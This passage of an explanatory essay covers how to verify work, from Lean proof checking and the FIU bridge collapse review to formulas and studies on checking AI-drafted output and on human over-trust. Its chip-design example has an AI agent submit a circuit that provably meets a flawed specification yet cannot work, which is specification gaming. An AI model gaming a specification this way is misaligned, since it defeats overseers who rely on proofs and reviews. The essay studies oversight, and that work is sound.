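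Software can answer the second and third questions, and most of the fourth. But Lean's kernel has had bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted the false proof because its kernel didn't check one kind of expression, and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving a report, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, argues that a second checker is still worthwhile because the false proof needed a separate bug in each checker, but people have to keep both up to date.

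Only a person can say whether the statement is the right one. This is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, because the statement is a single line of Lean, the only line people wrote for the project, and any mathematician can compare it with the familiar version. *Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay on using proofs to oversee AI, points out that checking such a translation takes far less work than checking the proof, but that a valid proof of a wrong statement is worse than no proof.

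Other statements take longer to read. The classification theorem refers to 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones, and a mistake in defining any of them could change the theorem's meaning. The specification of seL4 is about 4,900 lines long, more than half the length of the code. Wentworth expects a specification to take at least as much work as the program, and this one is shorter than that would suggest, but reading it still takes an expert serious work.

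A small example from chip design shows how a correct proof can fail to help. Two parts of a chip, A and B, share a memory that only one can use at a time. Each part sends a request, and a control circuit answers with a permission signal. The engineers write this specification:

1. A and B never have permission in the same clock cycle.
2. Whoever makes a request gets permission within four cycles.

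An AI agent submits a circuit that ignores the requests and gives permission to A in odd-numbered cycles and to B in even-numbered ones. The proof is short. No number is both odd and even, so A and B never have permission together. Any two consecutive cycles include one of each kind, so neither waits more than one cycle. Every step is valid, and the kernel accepts the proof.

But writing to this memory takes three consecutive cycles, and the circuit withdraws permission after one, so no write ever finishes and the chip doesn't work. The missing requirement is that permission lasts until the write is complete. The engineers may have thought it too obvious to mention. Like the allergy missing from a medical note, it is hard for a reviewer to notice because it isn't written down. Rereading the proof wouldn't reveal it either, because the proof has no mistakes. A simulation that tried to store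 a single number would expose the problem immediately, if it included a realistic model of the memory.

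## Checking a bridge design: the collapse at Florida International University

A bridge is expensive to correct once it is built, so highway authorities often require a second engineer to check the design before construction starts. On 15 March 2018, a 174-foot concrete span of an unfinished footbridge for Florida International University (FIU) fell onto an eight-lane road in Miami and killed six people. An outside firm had certified the design, but its review did not cover the joint that failed.

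The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed the collapse on errors in the design calculations and said an inadequate review contributed. Its report, *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019), reproduces enough of the calculations to show which checks could have caught the errors.

### The joint that failed

The span had a concrete deck and a concrete canopy above it, joined by a single row of 12 concrete members. Near the north end, member 11 sloped down from the canopy to the deck at about 32 degrees and carried much of the span's weight towards the support. Its lower end pushed outwards as well as down, like the foot of a ladder leaning at a shallow angle.

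The builders had cast the deck first and let it harden before casting the members on top. To stop member 11 from sliding, the design relied on steel bars that crossed the joint and on friction, which increases with the downward force. Under the US bridge code, and with the designer's assumptions about the concrete surface, the joint's capacity is

0.9 × (*S* + *P*),

where *S* is the strength of the steel bars, *P* is the downward force and 0.9 is a safety reduction. The bars provided 288 kips (a kip is 1,000 pounds of force). After the collapse, engineers at the Federal Highway Administration repeated the calculation that the designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, had made:

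| | FIGG's design | Federal recheck |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Downward force | 1,233 kips | 967 kips |
| Capacity | 1,369 kips | 1,130 kips |
| Sideways push (demand) | 978 kips | About 1,800 kips |
| Push divided by capacity | 0.7 | 1.6 |

FIGG overestimated the joint's capacity because it applied a safety margin in the wrong direction. Engineers normally multiply a bridge's weight by 1.25 to design for a heavier bridge than the real one. This makes sense when calculating the push on the joint. But weight also strengthens the joint by pressing it together, so the same multiplication made the joint look stronger than it was. FIGG also counted the weight of pedestrians, who might not be on the bridge. The federal engineers used the bridge's own weight without an increase, and their agency recommends reducing it by 10 percent.

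The error in the push was larger. One of FIGG's computer models represented the finished bridge and gave a push of 1,990 kips. FIGG used 978 kips from a different model, and the NTSB could not determine why. Yet FIGG took the downward force, which helps the joint, from the model with the larger forces.

Even the federal figure for capacity may be too high. It is based on a deck roughened before the members were cast, but the builders had not roughened it. FIGG's drawings did not specify roughening at this joint.

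A joint at the south end had a worse calculated result, with a force pushing on it of more than twice its capacity, but it held. Thicker concrete around it added strength that the calculation did not include. This kind of check can show that a joint breaks the design rules, but not which joint will fail first.

### What the reviewer agreed to check

Florida required an independent review because the bridge type was unusual. Under the state's manual, the reviewer was supposed to verify the design with different programs and methods, not simply check the designer's calculations. Such a review is reperformance, like an auditor's independent estimate. FIGG had planned to give the job to another of its own offices and had not budgeted for an outside firm, but state officials told FIGG in June 2016 that it had to hire one.

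The engineering firm Louis Berger bid $110,000 for ten weeks' work, and two other firms bid $85,000 and $63,000. Louis Berger told FIGG that its bid covered a very thorough review and that a lower fee might mean less effort. A day later, it accepted $61,000 and cut the schedule to seven weeks. Louis Berger and FIGG agreed in writing that the scope was unchanged. At the weekly rate of the original bid, the new fee would have paid for about five and a half weeks.

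In practice, the engineer who did the review modelled the finished bridge and calculated the forces within its members, but did not analyse the joints between them. According to the NTSB, the original bid included analysis of the joints. The engineer told investigators that he had suggested this analysis, but that he and FIGG had not agreed on the time and money for it.

He also left out the stages of construction. When the bridge collapsed, the main span was standing alone on two supports. The second span and tower that would have helped resist the push from member 11 had not been built, so a model of the finished bridge could not show what the joint had to withstand without them.

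The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had changed the written scope. Investigators from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety agency, concluded that FIGG knew the reviewer had not checked the intermediate stages, but that FIU and the state may not have known, according to ENR's *How Berger's Peer Review Role Figures in Potential Bridge Collapse Settlement*. In February 2017, Louis Berger certified that the plans for the span met state and federal requirements. The certification did not mention the missing checks, so a client could not tell from it whether the firm had done the $110,000 review or the $61,000 one.

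Louis Berger also lacked the required qualification. Florida required reviewers of complex concrete bridges to employ at least three engineers with five years' experience designing them. The state had rejected the firm's application in 2013, but its website later mistakenly listed the firm as qualified. Louis Berger told FIGG that it was qualified, and FIGG did not ask for the state's approval letter. State officials did not check their own records when the signed certificates arrived.

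A qualified firm might also have left the joints unchecked for a fee of $61,000. The state's rules required reviewers to consider the construction stages, but did not specifically require them to check every joint. The NTSB concluded that the collapse might have been prevented if the manual had required a qualified reviewer to do so.

### Hand checks and new models

Several simple checks could have raised doubts about the design. The effort estimates here are rough judgements, except the one for the new model, which is based on Louis Berger's schedule. The schedule allowed two weeks for modelling the bridge and calculating the forces, and modelling each construction stage would probably have taken longer.

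| Check | Effort | What it could have shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compare the list of joints with the calculations | Minutes | The final calculations left out three of the 11 joints |
| Work out the push from the downward force | Minutes | A downward force of 1,233 kips implies a push of about 1,990 kips, not 978 |
| Compare the safety factors with the code | An hour or so | FIGG had increased a force that helps the joint |
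| Compare the results of FIGG's own models | An hour or so | Two models disagreed by a factor of two about the push |
| Build a new model of each construction stage | Two weeks or more | The push was about 1,800 kips with the main span standing alone |

The first check makes omissions easy to find because the drawings list every joint. According to the federal figures, one of the three omitted joints was too weak because the push on it was about 960 kips and its capacity was 607 kips.

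The second check uses only the angle of member 11. A member at 31.8 degrees pushes sideways about 1.6 times (1/tan 31.8°) as hard as it pushes down, so FIGG's two figures could not describe the same force. An engineer with a calculator could have noticed this without knowing which figure was wrong.

The hand check would have helped only if the checker had gone on to ask about the stage when the main span stood alone. FIGG would have had a plausible answer for the finished bridge, where the tower and second span would take much of the push, but that answer did not apply to the earlier stage.

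Hand checks must also start from a reasonable estimate of the forces. For a simple truss, an engineer can estimate them from the weight and the geometry. It is much harder to estimate by hand how connected spans share a load, or how forces change as builders tighten steel rods in sequence and the concrete ages. Engineers usually need a computer model for that.

A simple new model can still be useful. Four federal engineers each modelled the span with different software, three of them in only two dimensions, and their figures for the push at the failed joint ranged only from 1,806 to 1,846 kips. Louis Berger had also built a new model with different software from FIGG's, but it represented the wrong stage and the engineer did not use it to check the joints. A few minutes of arithmetic on the joint that failed would have been a better check than those weeks of modelling.

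### How the engineers judged the cracks

Cracks in the concrete gave the engineers another chance to find the error. On 24 February, workers removing the temporary supports heard a loud crack and found damage where member 11 met the deck. On 10 March, a crew moved the span into place over the road and released the tension in two steel rods inside member 11. The cracks then grew much worse.

The builder, MCM, sent FIGG photographs on 12 March and described some of the cracks as rather large or of concern. Over the next three days, FIGG's engineers said at least four times that the cracks were not a safety problem.

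Measuring the cracks was enough to show that they were abnormal. Engineers often accept cracks up to about 0.016 inches wide in reinforced concrete, and the NTSB found that these were more than 40 times as wide. Florida generally treats cracks more than half an inch deep as structural, and some in a photograph from 13 March were three to four inches deep. But the state's rules left the evaluation of structural cracks to the bridge's designer, FIGG, whose own calculations indicated that the joint was strong enough.

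FIGG decided to tighten the rods again. Its engineers reasoned that the cracks had grown after the crew released the tension, so restoring it should return the span to its earlier condition. But tightening could not undo the damage to the concrete and steel, and the span now rested on different supports.

A hand calculation would also have raised doubts about this plan. Tightening one rod to 280 kips adds about 148 kips of downward force at the joint and 238 kips of sideways push. Even if the surface was roughened, as FIGG assumed, the extra friction would be at most 148 kips, less than the extra push. This calculation is too simple to settle the question, because it also implies that releasing the rods should have helped, but the cracks grew. This conflict was a good reason to analyse the damaged joint before anyone tightened the rods.

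Others asked for more checking. On 14 March, the company due to tighten the rods wrote that FIGG needed to analyse the bridge before any more work. MCM replied that FIGG had already confirmed there was no safety concern. The next morning, FIGG's lead engineer inspected the cracks and said they looked more significant in person than in photos, according to minutes kept by the inspection firm, Bolton, Perez. The firm recalled that someone at the meeting asked for an outside review of the repair plan, but the crew was already preparing to start.

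The span fell that afternoon, just after the crew had finished tightening the rods, with traffic stopped underneath. The NTSB concluded that tightening them was a change to the design and should have had an independent review. It also faulted FIGG, MCM, the inspectors, the university and the state for failing to stop work and close the road. They could have done both without knowing what had caused the cracks.

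### Matching the check to the structure

Requiring a separate firm to review every small structure would be wasteful, so some authorities set different levels of checking. Britain introduced certificates for the design and checking of road structures in the 1970s after several bridge failures around the world, according to Designing Buildings' *Design and Check Certificates*. The current approval process covers motorways and major roads, and Bridge Forum's *DMRB CG 300 Technical approval of highway structures* notes that most highway authorities use it. National Highways' *Technical approval of highway structures* (2025), a version that has since been superseded, sets out four categories:

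| Category | Who checks the design |
| --- | --- |
| 0 and 1 | Another engineer, who may belong to the design team |
| 2 | A team independent of the designers, which may work for the same organisation |
| 3 | A team from a separate organisation |

The designer proposes a category, and the approval authority must agree to it. They consider the possible consequences of failure, the design's complexity and the structure's lifetime cost. The boundaries between categories are flexible, and a design that departs from the usual standards typically moves up from category 0 or 1 to category 2.

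The Miami bridge would probably have been in category 3, since it was a rare type of structure over a busy road. Florida's rules also required a check by an outside firm, so the bridge was assigned the right level of check. The problems were the reviewer's competence and the scope of the review.

The British rules address both. For category 3, the approval authority has to accept the checker based on relevant experience and competence. The checker has to examine all aspects of the design, and the designer has to state any important assumptions about how the structure will be built. If the construction process would affect the structure differently from what the designer assumed, the authority has to agree before that part of the work begins. FIGG's plan to tighten the rods would probably have needed this agreement.

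These rules still depend on the checker doing the work. National Highways states that the approval authority will not review any calculations it receives, so it relies on signed certificates, as Florida did. A requirement to check "all aspects" makes it hard for an outsider to notice omissions. The NTSB recommended that Florida require reviewers to check the forces at every joint and to submit proof of their qualification before certifying a design. Given a list of every joint at every construction stage, even a client who didn't understand the calculations could see that nobody had checked joint 11/12 with the main span standing alone.

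## How much checking pays, and what happens when people check less

Longer checks catch more errors, but each extra minute usually catches fewer than the one before. Eventually, another minute would prevent too little damage to be worth the time. Lijo offers a formula for when this happens, based on how often the work is wrong, how long errors take to find and how much damage they do.

### When to stop checking

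Suppose an analyst is checking a short AI-drafted brief. The formula uses these quantities:

- *q* is the chance that the draft contains an error.
- *V* is the time the analyst spends checking.
- *κ* (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there.
- *R* is the time needed to repair an error once the analyst has found it.
- *c* is the time that an escaped error costs later, whoever has to deal with it.

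If the draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is 1 − *e*^(−*V*/*κ*), where *e* is about 2.718. This rule comes from a 1946 US Navy report on searching. If *κ* is 5 minutes, the analyst has a 63 percent chance of finding the error in five minutes and an 86 percent chance in ten.

In Lijo's example, *κ* is 5 minutes, *R* is 10 and *c* is 600, so catching an error saves 590 minutes. Suppose that after some checking, a share *p* of drafts still contain an undiscovered error. Another minute finds about a fifth of those errors and saves 590 × *p*/5 minutes per draft on average. That is more than the minute it costs only if *p* is above 5/590, or about 0.85 percent. This threshold is called *q*†:

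*q*† = *κ*/(*c* − *R*)

The analyst should check until the share of flawed drafts has fallen to *q*†, which takes

*V*\* = *κ* ln(*q*/*q*†) minutes,

where ln is the natural logarithm. If *q* is already below *q*†, checking is not worthwhile.

| Error rate before checking | Best checking time | Errors caught | Drafts still wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 50 seconds | 15% | 0.85% |
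| 0.5% | None | None | 0.5% |

At an error rate of 10 percent, the time lost to checking, repairs and missed errors totals about 18 minutes per draft, compared with 60 minutes if nobody checks. At 1 percent, checking saves only about four seconds per draft.

### Better drafts, easier checks and misplaced trust

The table shows that a better AI makes the work faster but not more accurate, as long as its error rate stays above *q*†. Cutting the error rate from 10 percent to 1 percent saves 11.5 minutes of checking, but 0.85 percent of drafts are still wrong after checking in both cases, because the analyst stops checking sooner when the AI is better. Fewer drafts end up wrong only once the AI is good enough to use unchecked.

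Making errors easier to find does improve quality. If links to sources halve *κ* to 2.5 minutes, *q*† falls to 0.42 percent, so half as many errors escape. The best checking time falls from 12.3 to 7.9 minutes at an error rate of 10 percent, but at 1 percent it rises from 50 seconds to about two minutes, because checking now finds errors fast enough to justify the extra time.

An analyst who trusts the AI too much appears to save time but loses more later. Suppose the true error rate is 10 percent and the analyst believes it is 1 percent. The analyst checks each draft for only 50 seconds and appears to save 12 minutes, including the time not spent repairing missed errors. But 8.5 percent of the drafts are wrong instead of 0.85 percent, which adds about 46 minutes of work per draft later, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes. Overestimating the error rate by a factor of ten would waste only 7 minutes,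 so an analyst who is unsure should check more.

To stop checking safely, the analyst needs good evidence that the error rate is below 0.85 percent. Finding no errors in 352 drafts would establish this with 95 percent confidence. But an AI with a true error rate of 0.5 percent, which is low enough to stop checking, has only a 17 percent chance of producing 352 clean drafts in a row. The 352 checks also have to be far more thorough than everyday ones, since a 50-second check misses 85 percent of errors.

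### Where the formula fails

Lijo assumes that a draft has at most one error that matters, that repairs always work and that the analyst never raises a false alarm. Lijo also assumes that the analyst knows the error rate, decides in advance how long to check, and counts the full loss from a missed error, including losses to other people.

The exact results depend on whether errors become harder or easier to find as the check goes on. Lijo tried both versions, and in each the logarithmic formula failed and the share of drafts still wrong after checking changed with the AI's error rate. But over-trust did not improve quality or slow the work in any of the 12 comparisons. If the analyst stops at the first error instead of reading for a fixed time, slightly more drafts are still wrong when the AI is better (0.84 percent when its error rate is 2 percent, compared with 0.60 percent when it is 30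 percent).

A more serious problem for professional work is that a particular checker may be unable to find some errors. In Panko's spreadsheet experiment, some errors seemed hard for everyone to find. Suppose an analyst can never find a fifth of the errors, such as omissions that only a specialist would notice. If the error rate is 10 percent, then after checking, 2 percent of drafts still contain an error the analyst can't find, and another 0.85 percent contain one the analyst could have found with more time. If the error rate is 1 percent, only 1 percent of drafts are wrong even without checking. In that case, a better AI does leave fewer errors in the finished work.

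### AI reviewers told the wrong error rate

Lijo tested parts of the theory on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the results do not measure how people check. Each brief gave revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies, based on reports they filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission from July 2026 onwards. A brief had either one planted error or none. According to the reviewer's instructions, looking up a figure took 3 minutes and missing an error wasted 10 hours. Looking up all nine figures was therefore worthwhile if more than 4.5 percent of briefs contained an error.

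When the reviewer knew the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but in 96 percent of reviews it looked up either all nine figures or none. It checked nothing in three-quarters of reviews at an error rate of 2 percent, and checked everything in every review at rates of 10 percent or higher. The formula predicts a gradual increase in checking, but it assumes a search that never ends, whereas here nine lookups were enough to find any error.

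Lijo then told the reviewer that 3 percent of briefs were wrong when the true figure was 30 percent. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5 percent of all briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when the reviewer knew the true rate. Given the stated times, over-trust saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes later. Telling the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the 3 percent figure unverified but still checked nothing.

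The AI that drafted the briefs made no mistakes of its own in 140 attempts. This gives 95 percent confidence that its error rate was below 2.1 percent, so at these prices nobody needed to review its work.

### How carefully people check

People often don't know when they have checked too little. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers each do six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code was wrong but passed the automatic tests. The participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions, but they fixed the error in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 79 percent of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the result 4 or 5 out of 5.

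Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. This fits the idea that longer checks catch more errors, though some of the extra time must have gone on the repairs. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the hidden errors and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Attention also seems to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors when the agent had visibly failed on the task just before, but only 1 of 11 when it had done one task correctly since the failure. Eleven tasks are too few to show how large the effect is, but the result matches interviews in which some people said they stop looking closely once an AI seems to be doing well.

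Errors are also easier to miss when they are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes this "prevalence effect" and notes that extra reviewers may not correct it, because they all get used to seeing few errors. Lijo's formula treats *κ* as fixed, but if people take longer to find errors as an AI improves, more of the remaining errors will go undetected.

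Higher stakes make people more careful, but only up to a point. In a survey reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9 percent of people said that a high-stakes subject prompts them to double-check an AI's answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested the effect of money. Participants answered questions about small visual details in films, and any AI advice they received was usually wrong. In one of the five experiments, some participants also gained or lost money on each answer:

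| | Said "I don't know" | Answered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% |

Participants asked for advice less often when money was at stake, but those with access to AI still did worse than those without it. In another experiment, access to AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 when no money was at stake. The sums were small, at ten cents per question where Marcoccia and colleagues report the amount. Participants also could not have known that this AI was unusually bad at film trivia. Professionals who could lose a licence might behave differently.

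Training and experience do not fully protect professionals from wrong AI advice. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI worked through invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those who received advice with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, even very experienced radiologists rated far fewer mammograms correctly when a suggestion they believed came from an AI was wrong.

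The effort of correcting an error matters more than the formula implies. In Lijo's example, doubling the repair time from 10 to 20 minutes barely changes *q*†. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort.

Showing people where an AI is unsure can shift a modest share of their checking from right answers to wrong ones. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants who saw how uncertain the AI was about its whole answer reported searching the internet for 51 percent of wrong answers and 40 percent of right ones. Without such a cue, participants checked right and wrong answers about equally often.

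An AI's accuracy alone does not determine how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's.

### When someone else pays for the error

People may also check little because a mistake matters little to them. Lijo discusses an experiment in which management consultants worked on a problem that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5 percent of the time. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60 percent of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes each but made 24.5 more errors per 100 consultants, so using GPT-4 was worthwhile only if avoiding a wrong answer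 was worth less than 47 minutes of a consultant's time. The published data are consistent with the consultants trusting GPT-4 too much, but also with their sensibly spending little time on an exercise with no client.

If an escaped error wastes 600 minutes but only 60 of them are the analyst's, the formula gives the analyst a threshold of 5/(60 − 10), or 10 percent. An analyst who considers only their own time would gain no time by checking drafts that are wrong one time in ten.

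*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict. A worker chooses whether to do a task or delegate it to an AI, and how hard to check the result. In the main example, the AI is right 65 percent of the time and the worker 75 percent. A right answer instead of a wrong one is worth 14 points to the worker and 26 to the employer. The employer also gives the worker's effort only 30 percent of the weight the worker gives it.

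Suppose doing a task by hand takes 2.5 points of effort. A worker who delegates it to an AI without checking the answer saves those 2.5 points but loses 1.4 through lower accuracy, for a net gain of 1.1. The employer saves 0.75 points but loses 2.6, for a net loss of 1.85. A worker who is good at spotting errors would check the AI's answer instead. If that worker catches 58 percent of the AI's errors and redoes those tasks, accuracy rises to 80 percent and both the worker and the employer gain.

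Small differences between workers can also lead to very different behaviour. With the same numbers, a worker who is poor at spotting errors does the task by hand if that takes 1.3 points of effort, but delegates it every time and checks nothing if it takes 1.5. In this theory nobody misjudges the AI, so telling workers its true error rate would not help, but making them bear more of the loss from mistakes might. Huang and colleagues warn that such incentives, and better AI, can backfire for some workers.

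### When there are too few checkers

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect a shortage of checking even where employers want it. Computing power keeps making work cheaper to produce, but checking depends on experienced people's time. They predict that firms will hire experts to check work where failure is expensive, as in healthcare, inspect samples of some other work, and leave much of the rest unchecked.

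In part of their argument, Catalini and colleagues assume that experts' pay rises faster than their checking speed. For example, if a reviewer with twice the experience works twice as fast but earns 2.3 times as much, each check costs 15 percent more. If pay rises more slowly than speed, experience makes checks cheaper. They offer no measurements showing which is true. They accept that some checks, such as those of mathematical proofs, need little expertise.

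There are signs that companies are short of time for checking. Tate and Yang, in *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, write that the person drafting a report used to do about 80 percent of the work and the reviewer 20 percent, and that AI has reversed these shares. Someone can produce a plausible 50-page report in half an hour, and an expert then needs hours to correct it. Overloaded reviewers sometimes "let it go". This account draws on an industry panel rather than measurements.

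A second AI used as a checker may share the first one's blind spots. Suppose the first AI makes errors in 10 percent of drafts. If the second AI misses a tenth of those errors, and its misses are unrelated to the first AI's weaknesses, 1 percent of drafts are still wrong. If it shares the blind spots behind half of the errors, it misses all of those and a tenth of the others, and 5.5 percent of drafts are still wrong. Catalini and colleagues warn that a firm may count all of this work as checked and not notice the extra errors.

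The risk is smaller when the checker consults outside evidence. In Lijo's experiment, the drafter and the reviewer were both Claude models, but in the over-trust test, whenever the reviewer looked up a figure in the company's own filing that exposed a planted error, it corrected the error. The experiment could not reveal blind spots shared by the two models, though, because the errors were planted.

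### Five options when a full check is expensive

Lawyers must verify AI-assisted work before they file it, however long that takes. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of court rules and professional guidance in New York, lists five options for a lawyer who finds verification too expensive. In the examples here, a hypothetical lawyer's client needs a brief in an unfamiliar area of law.

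| Option | Example | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decline the task | Refer the client to a specialist | The client may not be able to afford one |
| Forgo the tool | Research and write the brief by hand | The lawyer saves no time and can still make mistakes |
| Split the task | Let AI summarise the facts, which the lawyer knows, and research the law by hand | The hardest part takes as long as before |
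| Check fully | Use an AI draft, then research the law again from the beginning | The check may take as long as the work |
| Check partly | Read every cited case, but do not search for missing ones | A contrary decision may go unnoticed |

The professional duties permit all five but forbid relying on the tool without any review. A lawyer may still be liable for what a partial check misses, and it can easily miss omissions. Williams argues that only redoing the work can reveal omissions, but an opponent's brief or a list of required points sometimes reveals them too.

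Choosing sensibly between these options requires knowing how often the tool fails at the particular task, and Williams finds no adequate evidence of this for legal AI. The American Bar Association allows lawyers to check less when earlier tests give them a reasonable basis for relying on a tool. But a lawyer who tries a tool on 20 documents and finds no errors can be 95 percent confident only that it makes errors in less than about 14 percent of documents.

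Someone who checks only part of the work can keep track of the rest. In *Managing Verification Debt*, Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) propose that researchers record which AI-generated claims nobody has checked and which later conclusions depend on them. Before a major decision, such as starting an experiment, a named person would have to check the claims behind it or explicitly accept the risk. The proposal has not yet been shown to be useful in practice, and keeping the record also takes time.

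### Whether reviewers keep their skill

All of these options except declining the task require someone who can still do the work or judge it. If lack of practice doubled *κ* from 5 to 10 minutes in Lijo's example, the best checking time at an error rate of 10 percent would rise from 12.3 to 17.7 minutes, and twice as many errors would escape.

Older research on skills in general gives some reason for concern. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites evidence that people lose skills they do not use, and lose mental skills faster than physical ones. It adds that nobody knows how much checking ability an organisation needs in reserve, how long that ability lasts or how long it takes to rebuild.

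The best-known evidence from working professionals is a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. After their hospitals began using AI to spot these growths, experienced doctors found them in 22.4 percent of the procedures they did without AI, down from 28.4 percent before. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) objects that the study covered only 19 doctors, that the patients seen before and after the change differed in ways that affect detection, and that other measures of performance did not fall significantly. The decline may be real, but the study does not establish that AI caused it.

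Randomised trials can rule out existing differences between groups as an explanation, but so far they cover simpler tasks. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes one in which people practised fraction problems with an AI assistant and then lost access to it without warning. Without it, they solved 57 percent of the test problems, compared with 73 percent for people who had never had the assistant. The trial measured how well people did the work, not how well they checked it, and it cannot show what years of professional use would do.

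Newcomers may be at greater risk than experts. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes losing a skill from "never-skilling", or failing to develop it because AI did the work that would have taught it. Catalini and colleagues call the same problem in the labour market the "missing junior loop". Firms that stop giving routine work to junior staff save money now but will have fewer people able to check such work later. Catalini and colleagues suggest simulated practice as a substitute.

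Another remedy is to keep giving people some work that an AI could do. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes this for experienced staff, at a small loss of efficiency, and suggests giving juniors tasks just beyond their current ability. If reviewers did one task in 20 by hand before seeing the AI's version, they would stay in practice and the firm would learn how often the AI is wrong. That would take about 5 percent of the time needed to do all the work by hand. At that rate, collecting the 352 error-free comparisons in Lijo's example would take about 7,000 tasks.
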